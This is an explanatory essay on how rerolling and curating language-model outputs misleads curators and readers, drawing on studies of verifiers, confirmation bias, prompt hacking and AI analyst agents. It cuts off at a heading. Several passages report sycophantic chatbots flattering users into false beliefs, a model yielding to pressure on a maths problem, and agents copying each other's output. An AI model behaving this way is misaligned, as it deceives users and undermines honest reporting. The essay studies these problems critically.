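Reading essays is more like judging arguments than counting televisions. According to Edwards and Smith (1996), it was by then widely accepted that people scrutinise arguments against their beliefs more than arguments for them. Earlier researchers had suggested that people tend to take agreeable arguments at face value. If so, a curator has one value of f for agreeable texts and a lower one for the rest.

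Suppose half of a model's essays agree with the curator, and 10% of the essays on each side make a sound argument. Among essays that share their view, the curator accepts 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. They read opposing essays more critically, accepting 60% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones. Although the curator never rejects an essay for its conclusion, 77% of the essays they keep share their view. Only 25% of those are sound, compared with 57% of the opposing essays they keep.

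### Accepting what sounds plausible

A curator with no preference between conclusions may still accept a text because it makes sense to them. The psychologist David Perkins and colleagues, who studied how people reason about everyday and public questions, called this a "makes-sense epistemology". People tend to think about an issue until their position makes sense to them, then stop without looking for flaws in it. Language models are very good at producing text that makes sense in this way, so a curator who accepts text on that basis may need only one draw.

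*The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality* (2021) found that people who settled on a conclusion sooner were also more likely to see a causal link that wasn't there, such as between taking a medicine and recovering. One proposed explanation is that some people give extra weight to cases that match the idea they started with. The result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making people wait would prevent the illusion.

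The people who rate model outputs during tuning have a similar weakness. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that raters sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. Since developers tune models on such ratings, a tuned model's outputs may already favour what readers like to hear before a curator selects among them. Later work, including Batista and Griffiths's 2-4-6 experiment (2026), has examined how this agreeableness affects users' beliefs.

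None of these studies measured t and f for a person rerolling essays, but researchers have measured both rates for automatic verifiers, which have the same problem. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used programming tasks that came with a few tests, each of which runs a program on some input and checks the result. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on one set of tasks, and 50 on another. They then checked the programs that passed against a much larger set of hidden tests. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A wrong program that converted every number to an integer passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

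Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, even with unlimited retries. The share of accepted programs that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts allowed. Each draw was independent, but the models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, so late acceptances came mostly from hard tasks where correct programs were rare. This is why the proof accepted after thirty draws was less trustworthy than the one accepted on the first.

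Wrong programs from stronger models were harder to catch, although the programs accepted from those models were more often right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed the data for 17 models and found that f rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and that the tests pass every correct program. Then 97% of the strong model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 88% of the weak model's, despite the strong model's higher f. A curator who learned to spot errors in an older model's essays may likewise miss more of them in a newer model's, even if the newer model makes fewer.

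Verifiers that judge an answer by reading it resemble a curator more than tests that run code do. Iyengar studied eight language models as judges of answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On average, they accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a judge's acceptance would raise an answer's chance of being correct from 10% to only 17%.

Asking more judges did not help, because they tended to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers convinced at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one call with a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance rate to about 96% for correct answers and 53% for wrong ones. The best accuracy that unlimited draws could reach on the average problem stayed at about 72%. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the wrong answers were less uniformly convincing, and nine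 calls raised accuracy by as much as 4.8 percentage points. A curator who shows a text to several friends can expect the extra opinions to help only where the friends would make different mistakes.

Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested rerolling on a case where the model yields to pressure. They gave GPT-4o-mini a mathematics problem that it nearly always got right, then insisted that a particular wrong answer was correct. Its next reply was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. Other copies of the model, acting as checkers, approved 73% of the correct replies and 21% of the wrong ones. By the detector formula, rerolling until one checker approved would leave 32% of accepted replies wrong. When four of six checkers had to approve, it took 2,405 replies to get 1,000 accepted ones, of which 15.6% were wrong.

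Extra checkers can reduce the error rate much further, but how fast it falls depends on the most convincing wrong replies, which pass checks more often than the rest. Watts and Sokol estimated that reaching an error rate of one in a trillion would cost about 50 times as much as a single unchecked reply if all wrong replies were equally convincing. Allowing for differences in how convincing they were raised the estimate to about 109 times. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the experiment, which used one problem and one wrong answer.

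### Stricter standards

A curator who worries about accepting wrong texts can apply a stricter standard. This usually lowers both t and f, and it improves accuracy only if f falls by a larger proportion. Dorner and colleagues showed that when a verifier scores outputs, accuracy at a very strict threshold depends on the highest-scoring outputs. If the proofs a curator finds most beautiful are correct no more often than those they find merely good, holding out for beauty takes more draws without improving accuracy.

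A curator who has used a loose standard can't reliably predict how well a strict one will work. Dorner and colleagues proved that two verifiers can perform identically when they reject few outputs, yet as the threshold rises, one can approach perfect accuracy while the other approaches zero. This extreme case requires a verifier that gives its top scores to wrong answers. Even under a mild assumption that rules this out, accuracy might stop improving at any point or go on to become perfect, and a curator can't tell from the early results which will happen.

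In Iyengar's comparisons, a program that combined several verifiers' scores and kept the highest-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by the judges. On GPQA, the program was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single judge. Someone who had tried the program only on mathematics would have had good reason to trust it, but would have been wrong to use it on GPQA.

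Small error rates also add up when a curator builds a text one paragraph at a time. If 99% of the paragraphs they accept are sound, a 40-paragraph argument has a 67% chance of containing no unsound ones. At 95%, the chance is 13%. These figures assume that errors are independent, but an accepted error can make later ones more likely because the model continues from it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* notes that seemingly harmless errors in a verifier for partial outputs can grow into catastrophic failures as the text gets longer. It studies backtracking, which a curator using Loom can do by returning to an earlier branch point.

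Curators may be reluctant to go back, though. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (2020) found that people who were highly confident in a decision gave more weight to later information that agreed with it. The decisions were simple perceptual ones with little emotional content. If the effect carries over to reading, a curator who was sure of the opening will be slow to notice that the twentieth paragraph has undermined it.

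### Rerolling as search

The same formula also gives the best argument for rerolling. If f is zero, every accepted output is correct, however many draws the curator made. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language, comes close to this. If the model can't produce a valid proof, a sound checker rejects every attempt, and the search fails without misleading anyone. The curator may want the theorem to be true, but that doesn't affect the checker's verdict. The one remaining source of error is the translation of the theorem into the formal language, because the checker can't check whether it matches what the translator meant.

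A strict test is often worth using only because rerolling is possible. Iyengar studied a language model that judged proposed software fixes. With one attempt per problem, requiring a score of at least 0.5 from the judge lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and there was nothing to replace them. With more attempts, a strict threshold became the better choice. Rejecting correct outputs matters much less to a curator who can reroll, so they can accept a low t in exchange for a very low f.

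Curators can lower f by relying partly on checks that are more reliable than their own impression, such as running the code, redoing the sum or looking up the quotation. *T1* (2025) gives small language models tools for checking their answers. It proves, for a simplified case with two equally likely answers, that the best of several draws is correct more often as the verifier gets better at marking wrong answers as wrong.

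Where no such test exists, a curator may still be good at telling good outputs from bad ones. An experienced mathematician can often see that a proof is wrong long before they could write a correct one, and an editor can recognise a good sentence they would not have thought of. Watts and Sokol make the same point about their method, which depends more on the quality of its checkers than on that of its generator, and so suits problems where spotting a bad answer is easier than producing a good one. They proved that enough checkers can make the error rate arbitrarily low, provided that some good output is more likely to be approved than any bad one. An expert's judgment might meet this condition in their own field.

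Motives can also help. According to Kunda (1990), people who want to be accurate put more effort into reasoning, attend more carefully to relevant information and process it more deeply. But people who want a particular conclusion tend to choose the beliefs and strategies most likely to produce it. A curator may have both motives, and would then be better at spotting arithmetic errors than bad arguments for their favourite view.

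In fiction and comedy, taste can be the right standard. Someone who rerolls a joke until it makes them laugh has what they wanted, unless the joke stops being funny on the second reading. If they want to make other people laugh, their own laughter is an imperfect guide.

Experts can test their own skill. Iyengar's method starts with a small set of answers already marked right or wrong, and a curator could do the same. A colleague could take 40 short arguments that both consider sound, half for each side of the question, and plant an error in 20 without saying which. If the curator accepts 6 of the 20 faulty ones, their f is about 30%, though with so few examples the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 54%. Comparing the two sides would show whether the curator is more lenient towards their own view, but only if the difference is large. Planted errors may be easier to find than a model's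 own, so the test may underestimate f.

### The kept text as a draft

Many curators would answer that none of this applies to them, because they treat the text as a draft to improve or a hypothesis to test and never offered it as evidence. They have a good case, since how someone found a hypothesis doesn't affect whether it is true.

Even an unreliable filter can be useful to someone who intends to check what passes. The curator who was right 25% of the time would have to check four kept proofs carefully, on average, to find a correct one, and getting those four takes about 11 draws. Without the filter, the curator would have to check ten. If a careful check takes an hour and a quick look takes a minute, the filter saves almost six hours.

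Whether a wrong acceptance matters depends on how much harm it does. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and varied the penalty for a wrong program that passed the tests. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on the number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if generating programs were free. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempts. For a curator whose acceptances are right 25% of the time, keeping a text and relying on it is worthwhile only if a wrong text does less than a third as much harm as a right one does good. A curator who calls the text a draft is in effect claiming that its errors will do very little harm because someone will catch them.

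That claim requires a later check that can catch errors the selection missed. Suppose a second reader, like the curator, accepts 90% of correct proofs and 30% of incorrect ones, but makes independent mistakes. If the second reader also accepts the proof, its chance of being correct rises from 25% to 50%. If the curator rereads it and accepts it again for the same reasons, the chance stays at 25%. A second reading can easily be closer to the curator's rereading than to an independent check, as shown by the judges who agreed on the same wrong MATH-500 answers.

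A curator can later check a proof with a proof checker, or a program with new tests. For an essay on moral realism, the later check is often the same curator rereading it, and the draft becomes their opinion without passing any further test. A reader who rejects moral realism would be more useful. If people scrutinise arguments they disagree with, this reader will have a low f where the curator's is high, although they may also reject some sound arguments.

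People can also draw conclusions from a text that nobody meant as evidence, as janus nearly did about GPT-3 while rerolling stories.

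## Whether knowing about the rejected outputs protects curators and readers

The strongest objection to comparing rerolling with p-hacking is that curators have usually read the outputs they rejected, as Janus had with the rejected stories. They can therefore allow for those outputs when deciding what the kept one is worth, whereas someone who reads a p-hacked paper can't see the failed analyses.

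As the objection says, a curator could account for the rejected outputs. In the 40-and-10 example, a curator who gets the first favourable essay on the fifth try and counts all five draws should end up at 44%. A curator who dismisses the first four as glitches and takes the fifth for the model's real answer will end up at 80%. So will a reader who sees only the kept essay and mistakes it for an unselected output.

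Calling an output a glitch is sometimes fair. If a continuation collapses into repeated symbols, and this is equally likely whether or not the view is true, the curator loses no evidence by ignoring it. A coherent essay against the view still has a ratio of two-thirds, even if the curator calls it a glitch. Ignoring four of these makes the evidence for the view look about five times as strong as it is. Curators can check their judgment by asking whether they would have called an equally odd essay a glitch if it had agreed with them, though people who want a particular answer may not check.

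### Knowing the rule without seeing what it hides

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested people who knew exactly how a source selected the information it showed them. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, and added some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants could start only after correctly answering questions about this rule, and accurate estimates earned more money.

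In one round the first number was 150, and participants who guessed high then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so each had an expected value of 70. Including them gives an estimate of 110, while averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130. These participants' median answer was 120. A control group got the same information, but with a 70 on the screen in place of each missing number, and their median answer was 110.

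Enke scored the answers on a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the missing numbers and 1 means ignoring them. Over eight rounds, the people who had to infer the missing numbers scored about 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group. Few people consistently made a partial correction. About half the participants answered consistently enough to classify, and 87% of those either allowed fully for the missing numbers or ignored them.

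Enke concluded that many people didn't think of the missing numbers. Almost 80% of participants could work out what a set of numbers above or below 100 would average, so arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. A one-line hint to pay attention to the missing numbers cut the average score from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. Feedback on six earlier rounds made no apparent difference. People also did better when the visible numbers were easier to average, even though the missing ones were no easier to infer. Someone reading a long essay has far more to process than four numbers, and may be even less likely to think about the essays they can't see.

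Enke's participants were like readers who know that a text is curated, but they also knew the selection rule and the range of possible numbers. Few readers have that much information. A reader told only that "the author picked the best outputs" has to guess how often the model produces each kind of output and what the author counts as best.

The control group was closer to a curator who counts every draw. Enke classified 80% of its members as accounting exactly for all the numbers, including those that contradicted their first guess. This is good evidence for the objection, because it suggests people can use contrary information properly when they can see it. But the numbers stayed on the screen while participants made their estimates. A retry button typically replaces one output with the next, so the curator has to remember the earlier ones.

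### Choosing when to stop

Unlike Enke's participants, the curator also decides when the sample ends. Prager (2021), in *Information Sampling in Impression Formation Tasks*, describes experiments with Klaus Fiedler and Joachim Krueger that isolated this decision. Participants read a series of a person's traits and then rated how likeable the person was. In some experiments, the computer set the number of traits at random, and people gave more extreme ratings after longer series. In others, participants stopped the series when they felt ready to judge, and they gave more extreme ratings after shorter series.

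The reversal happens because people stop early when the first few traits agree and continue when they conflict. Suppose a model splits evenly on a question, and a curator reads three continuations, stops if they all agree, and otherwise reads ten. This curator will end up with a unanimous sample a quarter of the time, while one who always reads ten will get one about once in 500 sessions. According to *Sampling Effects through Self-Truncated Information Search*, a summary of a project funded by the German research foundation (DFG), small samples coincide with extreme judgments under virtually all plausible stopping rules.

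A person's sample can be distorted even if they have no control over what they see. Coenen and Gureckis showed mathematically in *The distorting effect of deciding to stop sampling* that the decision to stop can by itself produce an unrepresentative sample. They later found, in *The distorting effects of deciding to stop sampling information* (2021), that the distortion depends on the person's goal. When people sampled to choose between two options, the average of a sample could become correlated with its size. A curator deciding whether to accept a view has the same kind of goal.

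These effects come from the sample, and a curator who remembers how small it was can allow for them. Prager's experiments with a second group of participants point to a problem that is harder to correct. Each person in this group read exactly the traits that someone in the first group had read before choosing to stop. After short series, the second group's ratings were less extreme than the first group's. *Thurstonian Uncertainty in Self-Determined Judgment and Decision Making* (2023), a chapter on the same research, describes the second group's pattern as similar but clearly less pronounced.

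Both groups had the same information, so Prager attributes the difference to what was going on in the first person's mind. People's impressions of a text vary while they read, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, and they tend to stop when the impression happens to be clearest. The second person receives the text without that momentary clarity. Similarly, a curator may keep an essay when it seems most convincing, and a friend who later reads the whole session may find it less convincing.

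The people who chose when to stop resemble a curator who has seen every draw, while the second group resembles a reader with a complete record. The first group's judgments were more extreme than the second group's, even though the first group had seen everything. This doesn't show that they were less accurate, because there is no correct answer to how likeable a list of traits is. They also weren't rejecting traits or trying to reach a particular rating, so the experiments provide little evidence about a curator who wants one conclusion.

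Other evidence suggests that choosing when to stop can make judgments more moderate. *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision* compared people who sampled cases for themselves with people who read a summary of how often each kind of case occurred. Those who sampled gave more moderate judgments of how strongly two things went together. The proposed explanation is that people who estimate frequencies from experience overestimate rare events and underestimate common ones.

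If this also applies to rerolling, a curator can misremember a lopsided session as fairly even. In the 40-and-10 example, two favourable continuations out of twenty give odds of about 92 to 1 against the view. Someone who remembers four will calculate only 2.6 to 1. Moderation is the wrong response here, and a written tally would prevent the error.

The same paper cites work by Prager and Fiedler in which the impression was more likely to weaken when the information went to a different person than when the same person received it again. This is another reason for a curator to show the full session to someone else instead of rereading it.

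None of these experiments let participants discard information as faulty, so they can't show how often curators dismiss rejected outputs as glitches, or whether curators who do this could be persuaded not to.

### Examples chosen to fit a belief

In the 2-4-6 experiment by Batista and Griffiths, participants didn't know how the chatbot chose its examples. They rated their confidence in their guess from 0 to 100 after the first and third rounds. Confidence rose by an average of 9.5 points among participants given examples that fitted their current guess, although few of them had found the rule. It rose by 5.4 points with an ordinary chatbot and fell by 56.8 points with sequences from the random list.

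The large fall suggests that people notice when examples contradict them. A curator who reads contrary essays before rejecting them has seen some of the same kind of evidence as the random group, and has an advantage over someone whose chatbot never produced such essays. The confirming group saw no contrary examples, and the examples they did see were all genuine, so nothing looked wrong.

Batista and Griffiths didn't vary what people knew about the selection, so their experiment didn't test whether a warning would have helped. Other studies they cite give some reason for doubt. In one, people typed search terms that favoured their own hypothesis and didn't spontaneously correct for the one-sided results. In another, people rated agreeable chatbots as less biased than other chatbots. Users who aren't warned may therefore see no need for a correction.

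*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* examines awareness in simulated users, not people. Each simulated user starts out 50% confident that a claim is true. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. An honest reply reports one of two facts at random, each of which points towards the truth 60% of the time. A flattering reply supports the opinion the user has just stated, with invented evidence if necessary. The outcome measured was how often users became at least 99% confident of something false.

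For users who believed that every reply was honest, the risk was almost zero with an honest chatbot and 50% with one that always flattered them. Informed users knew that some replies might be flattery, but not how many, and estimated the rate as the conversation went on. Their risk was much lower, but still significantly higher than with an honest chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were flattery. Above that range it declined, because constant flattery was easy to detect.

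The paper stresses that informed users remain vulnerable, but being informed still protects them considerably. A user who starts at even odds needs evidence favoring the false claim by 99 to 1 to become 99% confident of it. Ville's inequality, used earlier to limit the curator's running total, implies that an informed user will meet evidence that misleading in at most 1 in 99 conversations. This limit is an average over the rates of flattery the user considers possible, so the risk at a particular rate can be higher. It also assumes that the user reasons perfectly and knows exactly how a flattering reply is chosen, which no real reader does.

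A chatbot that could only select true facts was less dangerous to uninformed users than one that could invent facts, but it was more dangerous to informed users, probably because selecting among true facts leaves fewer statistical traces. Readers of curated essays may face a similar difficulty. If a curator rejects essays they disagree with along with those that are incoherent or inaccurate, the remaining essays will contain few clues that the curator also selected for opinion.

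A curator who keeps a record is better placed than any of the simulated users, because they can look up how often they rejected a contrary text. The danger is that they may still carry on regardless. The paper describes two people, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose chat transcripts show that they came to suspect their chatbots of flattery while their false beliefs were growing, yet both continued to spiral. It also cites studies in which some people became more sceptical after noticing flattery, while others accepted it as valid or even desirable.

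### Readers of a simulated interview

A reader who sees only the final text has the least protection. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports the closest experiment, an investment game in which people could learn from the outcomes of other people's investments. Participants strongly neglected the fact that these outcomes came from selected projects, and this neglect did more harm when the other investors were more sophisticated. A likely reason is that sophisticated investors avoid more of the bad projects, so the outcomes people see are better than those of a typical project. By the same logic, readers would overestimate a model most when a skilled curator had selected its outputs.

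An interview posted on LessWrong shows how this can happen with text. The user lsusr had GPT-3 simulate Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the site, and asked the simulation about reasoning and how to improve it. In the comments, lsusr explained that a human wrote the questions and GPT-3 wrote the answers, but that lsusr had often generated several answers and kept the best.

One reader had found the text far more coherent than they thought GPT-3 could manage, and now felt misled because one of the model's crippling defects had been "papered over by human intervention". The reader had treated the interview as evidence about GPT-3 alone, when it was evidence about GPT-3 and lsusr together. Janus had nearly made a similar mistake even while able to see the rejected outputs, which this reader could not.

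Readers disagreed about whether the post should have carried a warning. One said they assume any GPT-3 text is cherry-picked unless the author says otherwise, because in their experience only cherry-picking gives consistently good results. This reader doubted that every post needed an explanation, but accepted that many people don't know about the practice. Another thought that not knowing had been good training in spotting nonsense.

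Lsusr then posted five uncurated answers to each of two prompts from the interview. The first prompt was a greeting, and most of the answers would have been acceptable in the finished text. One was "I am a simulation of me, yes." The second asked whether seeking truth was a better project than cataloguing biases, and the answers varied much more. One was just "Yes." Another called the grand unified theory of rationality correct but utterly useless and expressed doubt that reason persuades anyone. A third rambled about notecards before concluding that the trick was to notice biases, not to get rid of them.

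The complaint was about coherence, but these answers also differ in what they claim. By choosing among them, lsusr could have made the simulated Yudkowsky a defender of reason or a sceptic about it. Readers of the finished interview couldn't have known that the other answer was available, or that the greeting needed little selection and the second question needed more.

Five draws are enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. A fault that occurs in half of a model's answers has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in five draws, while a fault that occurs in a tenth of them has a 41% chance. Five draws still reveal much more than readers could learn from the interview alone.

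### What different disclosures give a reader

The shortest disclosure is the number of tries, which OpenAI printed beside its sample texts when it announced GPT-2 in 2019, including ten for a story about unicorns. Readers can infer from this that the story wasn't typical, but not whether the tenth text was the first acceptable one or the best of ten. These represent different amounts of selection (about 3.3 bits for a one-in-ten threshold and 2.0 for the best of ten). Even if the tenth was the first acceptable text, the share of acceptable texts could plausibly be from 0.3% to 34%. Readers also don't learn about any prompts that the company tried and abandoned, or what the rejected texts said, which they would need to know to weigh the kept text as evidence for a view.

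A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* doubted that numbers can correct an impression at all. Even readers who know about the selection may keep the feeling that the impressive examples gave them. Telling them that only 30% of completions were correct isn't the same as showing them the foolish 70%. The commenter's practice was to note where rerolls had happened or how many there were, describe the range of outputs near any impressive claim, and include some of GPT-3's failed runs, though the commenter thought that showing all of them would bore readers.

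Enke's results partly support the doubt. People who knew the rule still neglected the missing numbers, and the hint reduced the error without removing it. The control group, who had a rough value on the screen for each missing number, did much better. This suggests that a reader may not need every rejected essay in full. A line for each one, such as "against the view, well argued" or "no clear position", might give much of the same protection. But Enke's participants only had to average numbers, and it is harder to weigh a one-line verdict properly against an essay one has just enjoyed. The curator also writes the verdicts, so a reader may want to check a few against the originals.

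After the writer Thomas Basbøll posted an essay on sleep research that he had written with GPT-3, Andrew Gelman suggested giving the complete prompts and completions so that readers could separate Basbøll's contribution from the model's. Basbøll did this step by step in *Are Language Models Deprived of Electric Sleep?*, with his own words in bold, and also published his settings. Readers can see that the model began repeating itself in the third step, that he deleted the repetition, and that he added the sentence that turned the essay towards criticism of its subject and another that brought in the replication crisis. A count of rerolls would leave out this information, since Basbøll steered the essay mainly through prompts and edits.

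Even this record is incomplete. Basbøll mentions that it took a few tries to get a plausible list of references, but he doesn't show the failed tries. Most of the references in the list he kept were fictional, so looking plausible was a poor test of whether they were real.

Basbøll had set an option called "best of" to 18, so the service generated 18 candidates for each request and returned only the one that the model rated most probable. The essay took at least six requests, so at least 102 candidates never reached him. The informed-curator objection applies only if the curator has seen the rejected outputs, and nobody had seen these. The service selected for probable text rather than a particular opinion, but a probable essay may also take the more common view. Commenters told Basbøll that the setting was wasteful because it raised the cost of each request from about 4 cents to 25. Turning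 it down to 1 would also have let him see everything the model produced.

Publishing every output avoids most of these gaps, if the interface saves the outputs and the curator also keeps the prompts and edits. But few people will read a tree as large as janus's. A curator could publish the tree for anyone who wants to check it, and place a few rejected continuations beside the finished text at the points where its argument changed direction. The curator should pick these at random, because otherwise they could show the silly ones and leave out the good arguments for the other side.

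## What studies of repeated and reconfigured model runs have found

Researchers now use language models to label texts and analyse data. The effect of selection is easier to see in these uses than in essays, because each run ends in a number or a verdict. The economist John Horton warned about prompt hacking in 2023, when researchers were starting to use models as simulated economic agents. In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) liken rewording a prompt until the output supports a hypothesis to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one statistical test after another. They call the practice PARKing, short for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes".

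Their paper is an opinion piece and contains no data. They point out that statistical tests are neutral tools that people misuse, whereas training biases a model's output before anyone misuses it. They ask researchers to preregister prompts, by filing dated copies before seeing any results, and to document later changes. However, their advice on using language models for most data analysis is "just don't do it".

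Strictly speaking, a reroll draws again from the same distribution, whereas rewording the prompt or changing the settings or model changes the distribution. Someone checking for selection can make fresh draws from the same prompt, which will show how unusual a favourable text was if the curator got it by luck. If the curator got it by finding a slanted prompt, the fresh draws will be slanted too.

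### Labelling texts with many models and prompts

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often the choice of model and prompt changes a scientific conclusion. They had 18 models do 37 labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a party manifesto leans left or right, taken from 21 published social science studies. They then used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 plausible hypotheses about the texts. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that human labels gave.

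A researcher who picked a reasonable model and prompt at random had a 31% chance of reaching a wrong conclusion with the most capable models and a 50% chance with the smallest. Missing real effects was more common than finding false ones. The error rate was highest, approaching 70%, when the p-value was close to 0.05.

*Large Language Model Hacking* found that someone who tried every combination of model and prompt and reported the most convenient result could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, hide 98.1% of the true effects, and reverse the direction of 68.3% of them. Overall, this succeeded 96.3% of the time with a free choice of models, and still succeeded 66.5% of the time with only the top models. Requiring at least two prompts to a top model to give the wrong result lowered the rate to 56.7%.

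The 31% resembles the error rate of a single unselected draw, and the 94.4% resembles the success rate of a curator with many tries, although this hacker changes prompts and models instead of rerolling. Some of the hacker's success may be luck, since 56 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 94% of the time. But every model labelled the same texts, so the tests were not independent, and it is hard to say how much of the 94.4% is luck and how much is bias in particular models.

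The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors, compared with 21% for the task and 8% for the model's accuracy. Kosch and Feger's worry can still be justified, because even if wording makes little difference on average, someone who tries several wordings needs only one that produces errors in the direction they want.

Baumann and colleagues treated human labels as the truth, which is a weakness. If a test on those labels gave a p-value above 0.05, they counted the effect as absent, though some of those effects may have been real but too small to detect. They also estimated the risk of accidental error in a way that allowed for this uncertainty. Human labels did provide the best protection against false positives. Using only 100 of them gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, while methods that combined human labels with more than 100,000 model labels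 had rates of 10% to 40%.

### Running the same analysis again

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, came closer to rerunning one prompt. They gave 150 agents the same instructions and ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and asked them to estimate six yearly trends, including the trend in trading volume. Each agent was a language model that could write and run code, look at the result and decide what to do next. Each worked in a sealed environment because agents in trial runs without one had found and copied each other's output.

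The agents disagreed about whether trading volume had risen or fallen. Those that measured it in dollars found a rise of about 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of about 4.6%. Both measures are reasonable, and they can move in opposite directions when the share price changes. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation in the estimates, and agents that made the same choice got nearly identical results. Sixty of the 150 agents counted shares, so someone who wanted to report falling volume would need an average of 2.5 runs, at about $3.50 each.

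The spread doesn't reflect only rerolling, because 100 of the agents ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on its Opus 4.6. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation statistics, while all the Opus agents used variance ratios. Gao and Xiao conclude that much of the spread came from differences between models rather than between runs of the same model.

In a check with 35 agents running on OpenAI's Codex models, 34 measured volume by counting shares. Someone who wanted to report rising volume would need about 35 Codex runs on average, but fewer than two runs from the mixed group of Anthropic agents. Switching models would therefore get that answer much faster than rerolling.

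Some questions left the agents few analytic choices. Nearly all the agents found that the gap between buying and selling prices was narrowing by about 6.2% a year, and the OpenAI agents found the same. All 150 agents fitted a trend line, while 58% of the human teams who had worked on a similar task calculated relative changes instead, which no agent did. The agents may have chosen trend lines because their instructions were to report an average change per year.

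Gao and Xiao then tried to bring the agents into agreement. Written reviews by other AI agents led 42% of the original agents to change a measure but left the spread almost as wide as before. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports had a much larger effect, mostly because they copied them. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement among runs that were given the same example is therefore poor evidence that the example was right. The same applies to agreement among continuations generated from a single kept opening.

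Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) varied the model and the instructions separately in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. They had agents running on four models analyse three datasets, on red cards in football, AI assistance for programmers, and television news and political views. They fixed the quantity to estimate, so agents could not disagree simply by measuring different things. The television news estimates still ranged from negative to positive, even among runs that passed a review of their methods.

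It is less clear how much of this comes from chance alone. Bertran and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 to add random variety, but they give no single figure for the spread among runs with the same model and instructions. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, partly fill the gap by examining 204 of the football runs, all from Sonnet 4.5 but under five different sets of instructions. They extracted the analytic choices from each run's code, without a list prepared in advance, and found 17 that came up in many runs and were resolved differently.

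When tested on runs left out of the calculation, the decisions at those 17 forks predicted about 26% of the variation in whether the hypothesis was judged supported, but only 3% of the variation in the size of the estimated effect. The choice of how to calculate standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in an estimate, had the most influence on the verdict. A fair amount of the difference between runs therefore remains unexplained, even when researchers have the code for every run.

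The agents' written reports revealed about 64% of the decisions found in their code. Reports by human teams who had analysed the same football data revealed fewer, about 53%. A text can therefore be an incomplete record of how it was produced even before a curator discards the alternatives.

### Changing what the agent expects to find

Bertran and colleagues gave their agents one of five personas, or instructions about what outlook to adopt. One treated the hypothesis as probably false, one was neutral, and one treated it as true. The other two told the agent to search for the analysis that best supported the hypothesis, and the stronger of these made that the main goal. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under this strongest persona than under the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on television news and 66 points on programming. Merely telling an agent to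 expect the hypothesis to be true or false made a modest difference.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief was enough to shift agents' results. They gave each agent a short paragraph expressing a view, told it to analyse the data rigorously, and asked for no particular result. On one question, whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, agents with pro-immigration personas tended to report positive effects and those with anti-immigration personas negative ones. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data.

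Miao and colleagues could see how the gap arose because each agent ran 100 analyses, in ten rounds of ten, and then chose one to report. In the first round, the two groups' results were nearly identical. They diverged as agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and the final choice widened the gap. Both this exploration and the final selection contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions studied.

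According to their notes, two agents with opposite personas got much the same negative result from a simple analysis. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and planned to adjust for them. This adjustment is standard, but an agent that makes it only after an unwelcome result is on a forking path in Gelman and Loken's sense. Even when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with welfare attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained, compared with 0.020 in the real data.

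Belief may have mattered more for Miao and colleagues than for Bertran and colleagues because only Miao's agents had to run 100 analyses before choosing. Miao and colleagues found almost no gap when their agents had run only ten. The models and questions also differed between the studies, so this is only a likely explanation. If it is right, a curator's opinion will have little effect on the first draw they read and more on the fiftieth.

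### Whether agents p-hack without being asked

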